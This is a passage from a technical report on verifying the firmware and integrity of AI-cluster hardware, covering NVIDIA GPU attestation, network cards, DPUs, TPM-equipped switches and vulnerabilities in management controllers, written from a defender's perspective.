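Gu and colleagues could watch the driver start the GSP, but the GSP hands over to SEC2 inside the chip, so for that step they relied on a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. They infer that SEC2 produces the signed report, but think security would be the same if the FSP did, since both processors are inside the GPU's trusted area. The driver's code suggests that on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, SEC2 can start the GSP, so the H100's start-up order may not apply to newer GPUs.

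CENSUS, a security company that evaluated confidential GPUs in the cloud, found that the main attestation steps worked as expected. It also found that outsiders cannot independently verify the firmware those steps depend on.

### The keys and the signed report

The secret key in each GPU's fuses is called the Device Identity Key. At start-up, the GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive another key pair, the attestation key, much as DICE does. It then uses the Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, and uses the attestation key to sign its report.

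The certificate for the attestation key contains an identifier for the measured firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in a verification result, including one that shows whether this identifier matches the report.

The report has 64 records, according to Gu and colleagues. Each contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings, along with its size and the type of measurement. A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.

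### Checking the report

Verification takes six steps:

1. The verifier collects the certificate chain, partly from the GPU and partly from the driver, and checks it against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate.
2. It asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether NVIDIA has withdrawn any of the certificates. This request has its own nonce, so an attacker can't answer with an old reply from before the withdrawal.
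3. It sends the GPU a new nonce, receives the report, and checks the nonce and signature.
4. It uses the version identifiers in the report to fetch the driver and VBIOS manifests, then checks their signatures and certificates.
5. It combines the expected values from both manifests and compares them with the report. It also confirms that the manifests don't both give a value for the same record.
6. It produces a result with an overall pass or fail and a field for each check.

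The process for a single Blackwell GPU is identical, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

The separate fields help an operator decide what to do after a failure. Here are five of them, with likely causes.

| Field | Bad result | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Report nonce | No match | Somebody replayed an old report |
| Certificate status | Revoked | NVIDIA no longer trusts a key in the chain |
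| Manifest download | Failed | A network fault, or no manifest for that version |
| Measurements | No match | Altered or corrupted firmware, or a changed setting |
| Debug status | Enabled | Somebody unlocked the GPU for troubleshooting |

Version 1 of the remote result could include the records that didn't match, with their expected and actual values. For version 3, NVIDIA lists only "success" or "fail" as the outcome of the comparison. An operator may therefore have to compare the report with the manifests to find the changed component.

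NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which is a reversible form of revocation. The result then includes a warning. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists which VBIOS and driver versions work together in confidential-computing mode, and the status of their manifests. It also warns that operators using this mode can't go back to version 1.7.1 or earlier of the Hopper server firmware after installing 1.8.0 or later. That limits rollback attacks, but it's also a reason to test the new version on a few servers first.

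### Who runs the verifier

An operator can send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which checks it and returns a signed result. Anyone who trusts NVIDIA's signature can accept the result without repeating the check. NVIDIA runs the service in a protected environment that itself supports attestation.

Customers can instead use a local verifier, which runs the same kind of comparison on their own machine. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* says it needs no network connection after setup. However, NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows the software using NVIDIA's online manifest and revocation services. An isolated site would therefore need stored copies of the manifests and revocation data. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product for this purpose that requires an agreement with the company.

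NVIDIA rates its remote service as more secure than the two local options. This makes sense if the local verifier runs on the server under test, because an attacker who controls that server could make the verifier report a pass. An operator can avoid the problem by sending the signed evidence to a verifier on a separate machine.

NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its keys and supplies the expected values. With the remote service, it also judges the result. An operator can take over that last step by running a local verifier, but still depends on NVIDIA's keys and manifests. CENSUS criticised the signing process for concentrating trust in vendors.

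### What the "driver" measurement covers

The name of the driver manifest is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the GPU still passed verification after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver.

According to a reply, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The modified driver presumably loaded the usual GPU firmware, so the GPU's measurements stayed the same.

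This gap is serious because the driver handles the keys that protect the customer's data. In confidential-computing mode, the driver and the GSP agree on a master secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys derived from it:

*6 for the GSP + 6 for SEC2 + 32 for the engines that copy data = 44*

A malicious driver could leak the master secret or the keys while the GPU's report stayed accurate. Anyone who had recorded the encrypted traffic could then read it.

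To close the gap, the operator must measure the host-side software. In a confidential virtual machine, the main processor's attestation can cover the machine's start-up. The forum user suggests extending this to the driver with one of two Linux features. IMA can record a hash of each file before the system uses it, and dm-verity checks data read from a disk against a known hash. On an ordinary server, the operator can configure Linux to refuse unsigned drivers, then use the TPM to check that setting.

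### Combining CPU and GPU results

Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, checks a virtual machine and its GPUs in one request. According to Intel (2026), software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the main processor and the GPU driver. Intel verifies the processor evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. It then checks the signature on NVIDIA's answer and includes that answer in its own signed result.

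One request can cover up to eight GPUs, with an overall result and details for each. Intel's sample shows two Blackwell GPUs passing with driver 590.48.01 and VBIOS 97.00.D9.00.35. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel doesn't issue a result, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, which doesn't send the evidence to NVIDIA for judgement but still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data.

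Even if the processor and the GPU both produce valid reports, the verifier needs evidence that they belong to the same machine, such as proof that the customer's virtual machine shares an encrypted session with the GPU that signed the report. Otherwise, an attacker might combine a genuine report from the virtual machine with one from a healthy GPU elsewhere, while sending the customer's data to a different GPU.

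Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA propose a common format for these combined results in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (2026). An optional field records whether the parts are provably tied together, as "true", "false" or "unknown". A customer should release secrets only if every part is trusted and tied to the others. The cloud provider must also prevent anyone from adding a GPU afterwards, because the result describes the machine only at the time of the check.

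Another field records the purpose of the GPU's evidence. The GPU can provide evidence out of band, for example through the BMC, when the operator is checking its infrastructure, or in band to support a confidential virtual machine. A healthy result from an infrastructure check doesn't prove that the GPU is protecting a particular customer's data, so this field helps the customer reject evidence collected for another purpose.

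The sample result also shows why customers should read beyond the overall status. That status is "affirming", the format's word for a positive result, but the main processor's security status is "OutOfDate". The manifests also had no matching entries for two groups of GPU measurements, one for the GPU's fuses and one for some of its firmware. The sample is invented, so it isn't evidence of a fault in a real service, but it shows that the format lets a verifier approve a machine with old or unmatched components. Customers have to specify in their policies whether that is acceptable.

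The proposal was an individual draft, not an adopted standard, and was due to expire on 22 November 2026.

### GPUs outside confidential-computing mode

In 2024, the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* described GPU attestation as "effectively just Hopper", where it was part of confidential computing. NVIDIA's current attestation software has separate instructions for GPUs that are not in confidential computing mode. These instructions require a supported GPU but not a confidential virtual machine.

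NVIDIA's clearest documentation of GPU checks in ordinary clusters is for Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring service. A program on each server collects signed evidence from the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA's remote verifier. NVIDIA says these checks run daily or on demand, and that operators can see the results alongside their hardware inventory.

According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, this service supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, in systems that are not in confidential-computing mode. Operators with Hopper GPUs such as H100s in ordinary mode can use the service to track their health and reported versions, but not to get a signed check of their firmware.

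A pass also means less in ordinary mode because the host has more control over the GPU. An administrator can change many of its settings and write directly to its memory. Gu and colleagues tested how much confidential computing restricts this control on an H100. They read every 4-byte position in a 16 MB region used for control registers, about 4.2 million positions. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential-computing mode, 1,042 positions did, or 0.02%. NVIDIA has not published what each of these registers does, so outsiders can't tell whether those 1,042 are harmless.

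The two modes also differ in what happens after a failed check. In confidential-computing mode, a GPU accepts work only after the user or management software marks it "ready". Ordinary mode has no such step, so a GPU that fails the check will keep running jobs unless the operator's scheduler removes it.

Confidential computing slows GPUs to some extent. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that turning it on reduced a large language model's output on B300 GPUs by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. NVIDIA ran the test on software it had helped to optimise for confidential computing, so other workloads may slow down more. An operator worried about a compromised host might still accept the slowdown.

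### From eight GPUs to a rack

A large model needs many GPUs, so the verifier also has to check the connections between them. NVIDIA's first software for confidential computing on the H100 supported one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, supports several, but Gu and colleagues report that it encrypts only PCIe traffic, leaving data that the GPUs exchange over NVLink, their faster direct connection, unencrypted. NVIDIA says that up to eight Blackwell GPUs can work together with NVLink encryption.

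The result for each GPU can also list the identifiers of its connections to the NVSwitch chips. A verifier could compare this list with the switches' evidence to check that the GPUs are attached to the switches it has verified.

NVIDIA says confidential computing extends across its whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection between its GPUs and processors, including NVLink. Encryption keeps an eavesdropper from reading the traffic, but the operator still has to verify that each connected device is genuine and runs approved firmware. NVIDIA lists SPDM attestation for the rack's switch chips and network cards, so they can supply signed evidence too.

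In a talk in June, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), said it is hard to treat all these parts as one trusted system, citing inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. They also said the industry still needs ways to tie separate components together so that an attacker can't relay another device's report or substitute a part.

The format from Kostal and colleagues doesn't solve this. It assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, whereas GPUs that train one model in a rack do so constantly. Its rule that every part must pass also becomes harder to follow as the number of parts grows. Suppose each GPU and processor has a 99.9% chance of passing on a given day, with failures caused independently by harmless faults such as a missing manifest. The chance that all 108 pass is:

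*0.999¹⁰⁸ ≈ 0.90*

About one healthy rack in ten would fail each day, even before counting the switches and network cards. An operator would need a fast way to tell these faults from tampering, or a rule for isolating one part of a rack while the rest keeps working.

### AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators

NVIDIA's service can't verify another company's chips, because each manufacturer has its own keys and firmware.

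AMD sells its Instinct GPUs to server makers and cloud companies, so an operator that owns the cards can query them itself. It still needs AMD's certificates and reference values to check the responses. The S.A.F.E. report on AMD's MI300X can't replace those certificates and values, because it doesn't show which firmware a particular card is running.

Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, and mainly rent them out through their own clouds. Each company can inspect the firmware on its own machines, but a tenant normally has no access to the BMC or the circuit board, so it depends on whatever evidence the provider chooses to share. Cloud companies can give a tenant's virtual machine a virtual TPM, such as Amazon's NitroTPM, but it measures the software that the virtual machine started, not the accelerator's firmware.

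A buyer can ask any of these companies for the four things NVIDIA offers: device certificates that lead to a published root, a way to check for revoked certificates, signed reference values, and a verifier the customer can run. If a company keeps the certificates or reference values private, outsiders have to accept its own verdict.

### What a cloud tenant can measure

A tenant without access to signed evidence can still test some of a provider's claims by timing the GPU. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried this on five rented NVIDIA GPUs. Their program, which needs no administrator rights, measures how long each of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do its calculations, takes to read different regions of memory. These delays depend partly on the chip's layout.

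The tenant saves a summary of the delays, along with hashes of the program, its settings and the raw data. Alpay and Alpay call this record a topology certificate. Someone else can check its conclusions without a GPU.

The pattern of delays was very stable. On an RTX 5090 that ran at full load for six hours, the typical SM's delay varied by 0.09 clock cycles. Alpay and Alpay then compared this GPU with an RTX PRO 6000, and their method assigned all 358 SMs to the correct GPU. But these are different products, so the result doesn't show that the method could detect a dishonest provider swapping one card for another of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that cards of the same model also differ.

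There is more direct evidence that the method can identify a GPU's type. The B200 contains two pieces of silicon joined together, and the program found two groups of 74 SMs. An SM took about 308 cycles to read memory on the other piece, compared with 278 on the same piece. The H200 also had two groups, with 66 SMs in each, but the older V100 had no such division, so a tenant who paid for a B200 could use the program to detect that they had received a V100.

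Alpay and Alpay also estimated each server's location from the time that messages took to reach it from computers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. A round trip of 0.79 milliseconds therefore sets a maximum distance:

*½ × 0.00079 s × 200,000 km/s = 79 km*

A provider can delay its replies to make a server seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Using measurements from 168 computers, the method placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried. For the V100, the estimate was within 270 km.

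Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that none of these measurements can verify firmware. A GPU with altered firmware could have the same memory delays and be in the right building. The certificate also isn't signed with a key that only the GPU holds, so a provider that controls the host might be able to falsify the timings before the tenant records them.

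## How are network cards and switches checked?

NVIDIA's recent network cards and DPUs can sign a report of their start-up firmware through SPDM, and operators can compare most of these reports with NVIDIA's manifests. A switch needs several checks because it contains both a forwarding chip that moves traffic and a small computer that manages the switch. Signed start-up reports usually leave out applications that start later, changes to a switch's configuration, and the firmware in optical modules, so operators have to check those in other ways.

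### What an attacker could reach

An AI cluster has a front-end network, which connects it to users and applications, and a back-end network, which connects the GPUs to one another. During training, GPUs in different servers exchange gradients over the back-end network through network interface cards (NICs). An attacker who controls one of these cards could read any unencrypted gradients that pass through it, or change them and damage the model. The card might also reach the server's memory through direct memory access.

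A compromised DPU can do more harm than an ordinary network card because it enforces network rules as well as carrying traffic. Cloud companies use DPUs on the front-end network to keep customers apart. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, the BlueField-4 DPU also configures the ConnectX-9 cards on the back-end network. NVIDIA calls this design BlueField Astra and says it gives the DPU control of all network traffic to and from the server for the first time. A customer with full control of the host can't see or change the network rules, but an attacker who took over the DPU could change them on both networks.

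An attacker who controls a switch's management computer can make the forwarding chip copy traffic to another port, reroute it or drop it, all without altering the chip's firmware.

| Device | What the operator needs to check | What an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|
| NIC | Card firmware, security settings, debug access | Traffic through one card, and possibly the server's memory |
| DPU | The same, plus the firmware of its processors and BMC, its operating system and its applications | All of the above, plus the rules that separate customers |
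| Switch | Forwarding-chip firmware, the management computer's firmware and operating system, the BMC, the configuration | Unencrypted traffic from many servers, and the routes it takes |

### Which NVIDIA devices can sign a report

NVIDIA's list of network devices that support SPDM, *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0*, doesn't include the BlueField-4 DPU, although the trade publication Converge Digest says it supports SPDM 1.1. Buyers of Vera Rubin racks should ask NVIDIA about the discrepancy, because so much of the network depends on this DPU.

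Manifests have arrived more slowly than SPDM support. Version 5.0 of NVIDIA's attestation documentation, from March 2026, still said support for the BlueField-3 DPU's measurements would come in a future release. The newest version, 6.0, says NVIDIA's manifest service now covers the DPU.

| Device | Signs reports through SPDM? | Manifest from NVIDIA? |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards | Yes | Yes |
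| BlueField-3 DPU | Yes | Yes, listed in version 6.0 |
| BlueField-4 DPU | Not listed | Not listed |
| NVLink6 switch chip | Yes | Not listed |
| GB200 switch tray | Yes, through separate security chips | Yes, one set for each update package |

NVIDIA may still publish a manifest for the NVLink6 chip. Its *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* marks which of the chip's measurements belong in a manifest, so the company has at least planned one. Until then, an operator can get a signed report from the chip but has to compare it with a baseline from its own switches.

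### What a network card reports

The ConnectX-8 reports many more values than the five in the ConnectX-7 manifest. It gives separate hashes for the card's firmware and its security controller's firmware. Four more hashes cover configuration, two for settings from NVIDIA and two for settings from the equipment maker. NVIDIA includes all four in the manifest, so a verifier can detect a change to these settings without keeping a baseline for each card.

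Two further values tie the report to the card's certificates. Each should match a firmware identifier in one of those certificates. If either does not match, the certificates and the report describe different firmware, and the verifier should reject both.

The measurements a ConnectX-8 reports also depend on the version of its measurement layout. In layout 1.1.0, the field that now shows debug access was reserved, and the card set every bit in it to 1. In layout 1.2.0, a 1 in that field means that somebody has applied a debug token. A verifier that ignored the layout version would therefore treat every healthy card with the old layout as unlocked. Layout 1.3.0 added the minimum security versions, so an operator who wants to use them to check rollback protection may first have to update the firmware.

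### Why a DPU's boot report says little about its applications

An operator has to query a BlueField DPU twice. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes one target for the firmware of the DPU's network hardware and Arm processors, and another for the DPU's management controller. The controller has separate firmware and a separate root of trust, so querying only the first target would not check it.

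Each request can include a new nonce, and the DPU adds an entry to its event log whenever someone requests measurements. The interface uses only NVIDIA's certificate chain. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, the DPU can also store a customer's own chains, but the operator would need something other than this interface to use them.

Only three of the BlueField-3's 11 measurements are hashes of code. They cover the firmware of its security controller, network hardware and Arm processors. The Arm processors then start an operating system, which runs the applications that do most of the DPU's work. NVIDIA's list of measurements has no entry for any of these applications, which include a virtual switch, storage services and security monitoring.

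Suppose a DPU starts at nine with approved firmware. At eleven, an attacker logs in with a stolen password and replaces the virtual switch with a version that copies a customer's traffic. The operator requests a report at noon. The signature is valid, the nonce is new, and all three hashes match the manifest, because the attacker didn't change the firmware.

On an ordinary server, Linux can keep recording hashes in the TPM after start-up, so a new program would leave a trace. The documentation for NICo, NVIDIA's server-management software, says that DPUs don't support measured boot because they have no TPM. NICo therefore can't check a DPU's operating system the way it checks a host's.

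The operator can reduce the risk by restricting who can log in to the DPU and by reinstalling its operating system from a known image between customers. It can also hash the installed applications and compare the hashes with an approved list. But an attacker who controls the DPU's operating system could return false hashes, so this check works best against mistakes and intruders with limited access.

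### How a switch with a TPM proves what it started

Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, set out a procedure for switches, routers and firewalls. They work for Juniper, Cisco and the NSA. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the document as RFC 9683, which gives guidance and isn't a formal standard. The procedure has five steps:

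1. As the switch starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. It writes the hash in a boot log and extends a TPM register with it.
2. The verifier sends a new nonce and asks for the registers it wants to check.
3. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values. The switch returns this quote with the boot log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It then replays the log, which means recalculating the register values from the entries, and compares the results with the quote.
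5. The verifier compares the log entries with reference values from the manufacturer or another source it trusts.

The verifier shouldn't trust the switch if any of these checks fails or the answer takes too long. The verifier can skip checking the log if a register already holds a known-good value.

Most registers come in pairs, with an even-numbered one for code and an odd-numbered one for the related settings, so an administrator can change a start-up option without affecting the code's value.

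Firmware and boot loaders normally start in a fixed order, so the verifier needs only one expected value per register. Once the operating system is running, it starts programs in an order that varies, which changes the register's final value. The verifier then has to check the log entry by entry, and a single register may cover thousands of entries.

#### A worked boot log

The toy hash from the DICE example protects a log with four entries. A real switch would spread these entries over several registers, but one is enough to show the method. The register starts at 0, and the TPM extends it with each measurement in turn. After the first entry, the register holds 9273. The approved boot loader's measurement is 4821, so the TPM hashes 92734821 and gets 2304. An attacker then alters the boot loader, which changes its measurement to 3391.

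| Entry | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement after the attack | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEFI firmware | 2150 | 9273 | 2150 | 9273 |
| Boot loader | 4821 | 2304 | **3391** | **2958** |
| Kernel | 7303 | 6151 | 7303 | **4752** |
| Start-up settings | 1196 | 7544 | 1196 | **7283** |

The kernel and settings are unchanged, but the register differs at every step after the boot loader. The TPM signs 7283 instead of 7544.

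If the switch sends an accurate log, the replay also gives 7283, which confirms that the log is complete. The verifier then finds that 3391 isn't an approved measurement, which identifies the boot loader as the altered part.

The attacker might instead edit the log to show 4821. The verifier then replays the log and gets 7544, which doesn't match the signed 7283, so it rejects the switch. The mismatch shows that someone changed the log, but not which component they were hiding. With a real hash function, the attacker couldn't find an extra measurement that would bring the register back to the approved value.

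As with any measured boot, the method fails if the attacker controls the first code to run.

#### Quotes from the wrong switch

A compromised switch might forward the verifier's request to a healthy switch and return that switch's quote. To prevent this, Fedorkow and colleagues require two certificates that name the same serial number. The verifier uses one to confirm which switch it has connected to, and the other to confirm which TPM signed the quote. If the serial numbers differ, the quote came from another device.

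The certificates can't reveal that a thief has moved a genuine TPM into a counterfeit switch, so Fedorkow and colleagues advise owners to protect the equipment physically. Their procedure also excludes continuous checks of running software, so it has the same limit as a DPU's boot report.

### Two routes into an NVIDIA switch tray

NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray has security chips, whose SPDM reports the BMC collects, and a TPM, which reports on the boot loaders and some UEFI settings. NVIDIA says the BMC can't supply the TPM's quotes, so a verifier has to get them from the switch's operating system, through two separate management ports. A verifier connected only to the BMC won't receive evidence about the boot loaders.

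The operator may not have reference values for every register in the quote. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) gives them for register 0, which covers the core UEFI firmware, and register 7, which covers the secure boot policy, but not for register 4, which covers the boot loaders. An altered boot loader would change register 4, but a verifier that followed NVIDIA's advice to ignore measurements without a reference value would still pass the switch. Secure boot might block the altered code, but if it didn't, the operator would need its own baseline for register 4 to notice the change.

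The SPDM reports are more complete in that they cover both stored copies of each component's firmware. NVIDIA's manifest requires the copies to be identical, so a switch with an outdated backup fails the comparison until the operator updates the backup. This helps prevent a switch from returning unnoticed to an old version with known flaws.

Not all NVIDIA switches offer both SPDM and TPM attestation. The manual for NVLink switches has sections on both, but the manual for InfiniBand switches, which connect servers in many AI clusters, lists only the TPM (NVIDIA, *Attestation*, 2026).

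### SONiC, Cisco and Arista switches

Switches from other companies mostly rely on secure boot, with remote attestation as an addition on some models.

SONiC is an open-source operating system that runs on switches from many manufacturers. Its secure boot feature signs the boot loaders, the kernel and the kernel modules, which are pieces of code that the kernel loads as needed. This feature is off by default. An operator has to turn it on when building the software, and the switch's hardware has to support it.

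SONiC can also check the signature on a new version before installing it. ycoheNvidia, the contributor who proposed this check, says it needs secure boot to be on in the BIOS and the signing certificate to be stored there. The SONiC design document confirms that secure boot must be on. The same BIOS setting therefore controls both secure boot and this check, which is a good reason to monitor register 7.

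Support for secure boot differs between switches that run the same operating system. Dell's instructions for Enterprise SONiC include a command that can report secure boot as "not supported" or "Disabled". Switches that ran version 4.1 or earlier need a fresh installation before they can use secure boot. An operator should run the command on every switch, because a recent software version does not guarantee that secure boot is on.

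An operator that builds its own copy of SONiC can sign it with its own key, so that its switches refuse software the operator hasn't approved. But the operator then has to protect that key. In July 2025, a SONiC contributor pointed out that each build used one long-lived key to sign about 3,600 kernel modules, and proposed letting operators sign the modules with a different key so that they can keep the main key under stricter control (bhouse-nexthop, 2025).

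When a Cisco Nexus 9000 switch starts, a dedicated security chip checks the first piece of code, which checks the BIOS, and so on up to the operating system. According to Cisco (2023), the operating system then has the security chip verify kernel modules, software packages and the software that controls the forwarding chip. SONiC's list of signed components doesn't include software packages, so Cisco's checks appear to extend further into the running system.

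Cisco also checks for swapped chips. At the factory, it stores the identifiers of the processors, forwarding chips and other parts in the security chip. Each time the switch starts, it collects the identifiers again and stops if they don't match. This could catch a replaced forwarding chip that a firmware hash check would miss, although a counterfeit that copied the identifier might pass.

These features vary by model. Cisco's newer 6000 Series switches have secure boot on by default, and Cisco says that a module that fails the check doesn't start. The checks can also have flaws. A Cisco advisory reproduced by GCVE, a vulnerability database, describes a way to bypass image-signature checks on several Nexus product lines. The flaw affected only models that support secure boot, so switches with the feature still needed updates.

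Arista also signs its operating system, EOS. On supported models with secure boot turned on, the boot loader won't load an EOS image without a valid signature. As with SONiC and Cisco, an operator needs to confirm that each model it buys supports secure boot and has it turned on.

Secure boot alone sends no proof to a remote verifier. *Building Trustworthy Network* (Kandula, 2023), a talk for network operators, describes a server that collects signed evidence from each device, compares it with known-good values and keeps a timeline of the results. The industry project OpenConfig publishes a common interface for registering and attesting devices through their TPMs (Ecosyste.ms). If manufacturers adopt it, an operator could use one verifier for several brands of switch, but would still need reference values from each manufacturer.

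### Parts that need a separate check

#### Optical modules

A plug-in module at each end of a fibre-optic cable converts electrical signals to light and back. High-speed modules contain a small processor with its own firmware, which operators can often update. The switch can read a module's manufacturer, serial number and firmware version, but the module supplies these details itself and normally doesn't sign them.

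A TPM's boot log covers the code that the management computer starts, so a module's firmware doesn't appear in it. The operator can compare the firmware version each module reports with an approved list and buy from suppliers it trusts, but neither step would reveal altered firmware that reports the expected version.

The most likely harm from an altered module is a broken or unreliable link, which can stall a training job that spans many servers. If the servers encrypt their traffic, a module can't read it, and can't change it without being detected.

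#### Forwarding-chip firmware

The forwarding chip may load its own firmware, separately from the management computer. Whether a signed report covers that firmware depends on the design. In the GB200 tray, a neighbouring security chip measures the NVSwitch firmware, while the newer NVLink6 chip reports its own firmware. On a switch that has only a TPM, the forwarding chip's firmware appears in the evidence only if the management software measures it before loading it.

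An operator can ask the manufacturer which log entry or measurement covers the forwarding-chip firmware. If none does, the best remaining evidence is the signature check when the switch loads that firmware and the version the chip reports afterwards.

#### Running configuration

A switch's configuration determines where traffic goes and who can log in. Fedorkow and colleagues classify settings and credentials separately from code, and a switch can measure all three at start-up. But administrators change routes and access rules while the switch is running. An intruder with an administrator's password could add a rule that copies one customer's traffic to another port without changing any firmware hash.

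To find such a rule, the operator has to download the running configuration and compare it with the approved version. The operating system supplies this configuration, so an attacker who has altered the operating system can make it leave out the extra rule. The operator should therefore verify the start-up evidence first, and can also compare the configuration with the traffic that neighbouring devices observe.

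### How far an isolated management network helps

Many operators put management ports on a separate network that customers and the internet can't reach. An attacker who controls a customer's server then can't connect directly to a switch's login page or exploit a flaw in it. NVIDIA's switch trays have dedicated management ports, and BlueField Astra sends the rules for the back-end network through the DPU's own management port.

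This is useful for equipment that can't sign a report, such as optical modules and older switches, because it leaves fewer ways to change their firmware. It doesn't help if someone altered the firmware before delivery. It also doesn't stop attacks through the ports that carry ordinary traffic, or from a host allowed to update its own network card.

If the management network connects every switch, DPU and BMC in a cluster, an intruder who takes over one device may also be able to use the network to reach the rest. Operators can limit this risk by dividing the network into sections and allowing each device to communicate only with the management servers it needs.

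Although the TPM signs its quotes, Fedorkow and colleagues recommend a secure connection and suggest keeping attestation records confidential. The records show which software version each switch runs, and an attacker could use that to choose a known flaw to exploit.

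## How are management controllers checked?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) can check the signature on new firmware before installing it, and check its stored firmware each time it starts. Some servers also have a separate security chip that reads the firmware in the BMC's flash memory before letting the BMC run. The chip's signed report is the best routine evidence, because the BMC's software can't forge it.

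### Making a change and hiding it

The BMC installs firmware on other parts of the server and reports their firmware versions to the operator. An attacker who controls it could install an altered BIOS and keep returning the approved version number through Redfish. The attacker could also edit the BMC's event log, so the log can't be relied on to reveal the change. Neal Ziring of the NSA warned in 2023 that organisations often overlook the defences of these controllers.

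A compromised BMC can't forge the reports that other components sign. The same method can check the BMC itself if another chip holds the signing key. In the GB200 switch tray, a security chip beside the BMC measures the BMC's firmware and signs the result. The BMC still fetches and delivers that report. NVIDIA's sample output lists the BMC as both the component the chip protects and the requester of the evidence.

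The tray's command-line tool lets an administrator leave out the nonce, in which case the BMC generates one. A compromised BMC could then return an old nonce with the old report that matches it, so the operator should always supply the nonce.

### What NVIDIA's security team found

According to *Breaking BMC* (2023), DEF CON's summary of an August 2023 conference talk, NVIDIA's offensive security team found remotely exploitable flaws in AMI's MegaRAC software while examining one of NVIDIA's own products. The team eventually found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

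The team didn't have the source code, so it had to reverse engineer a firmware image from a device, working out from the machine code what the program does. The flaws ranged from careless handling of passwords to memory errors. For example, the BMC encrypted its users' passwords but stored the keys beside them. NVIDIA says the memory errors were not difficult to exploit, because the BMC lacked defences such as loading code at unpredictable addresses and refusing to run data as code.

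The team then tested how much control over the server the BMC gave them. The BMC's remote keyboard and screen let administrators work on a machine as if they were standing in front of it. On a machine with Secure Boot off, the team used them to change how the host started and get into its operating system without a password.

The BMC could also write directly to the flash chip that holds the host's firmware and start-up settings. The team used this access to change the settings, and confirmed by testing that they could turn Secure Boot off. Someone who controlled the BMC could therefore disable an operator's Secure Boot without logging in to the host.

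A verifier that checks register 7 of the host's TPM, which records the Secure Boot policy, would detect the change after the next restart. A UEFI password helps less because, although it can stop an intruder from changing settings on the remote screen, it wouldn't necessarily stop a direct write to the flash chip.

AMI fixed the flaws, and NVIDIA published its own vulnerability notices at the same time so that its customers didn't have to wait for each supplier. The study is strong evidence about one widely used package as it stood in 2023, but weaker evidence about current versions. NVIDIA advises buyers to ask how a supplier builds and tests its BMC firmware and to insist on the missing memory protections.

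### The second controller on GPU boards

NVIDIA's HGX boards, which hold the GPUs in many companies' AI servers, have their own management controller, the HMC. An operator might expect this to keep an intrusion from spreading, since an attacker who took over the server's BMC would still have to break into the HMC.

A flaw called CVE-2024-0114 removed that barrier on boards with eight Hopper GPUs. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) describes how someone with administrator access to the BMC could gain administrator access to the HMC too, and from there run code, tamper with data or disable the controller. Its severity score is 8.1 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) classifies the flaw as an internal component exposed through debug access. NVIDIA has released a security update for it, according to UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025).

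INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a flaw in the next generation of systems (GB200, GB300 and B300) in the same words as the earlier one. NVIDIA released a fix on 16 September 2025, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025). Operators therefore shouldn't count the BMC and the HMC as independent sources, although the matching descriptions don't prove that the two flaws had the same cause. Even if both report the same firmware version for a GPU, an attacker with one BMC password might have falsified both reports on an unpatched system.

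The operator should list the HMC's firmware separately in its inventory. After an intrusion into the BMC, the operator should treat the HMC as compromised too until the HMC's firmware has been checked or reinstalled. The GPUs' signed reports remain useful in the meantime, because neither controller has the keys that sign them.

### At update, at start-up and from a separate chip

#### The update check

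When an administrator uploads new firmware, the BMC checks the manufacturer's signature before writing anything to flash. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how this works on Supermicro's boards. The BMC takes the public key from the firmware it is already running and the signature from the uploaded file. It then checks the signature against the signed parts of the file.

This check catches files altered without the private key or damaged during download. It can't catch firmware written to the flash chip some other way, such as with a device programmer in a warehouse. Because the running firmware performs the check, a BMC with an implant can skip it, or falsely report a successful update, as iLOBleed did.

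#### The start-up check

At start-up, code in the BMC's ROM verifies the bootloader in flash, the bootloader should verify the kernel, and the kernel should verify the remaining files. These checks examine what is in the flash, so an altered stage fails even if the attacker bypassed the update process.

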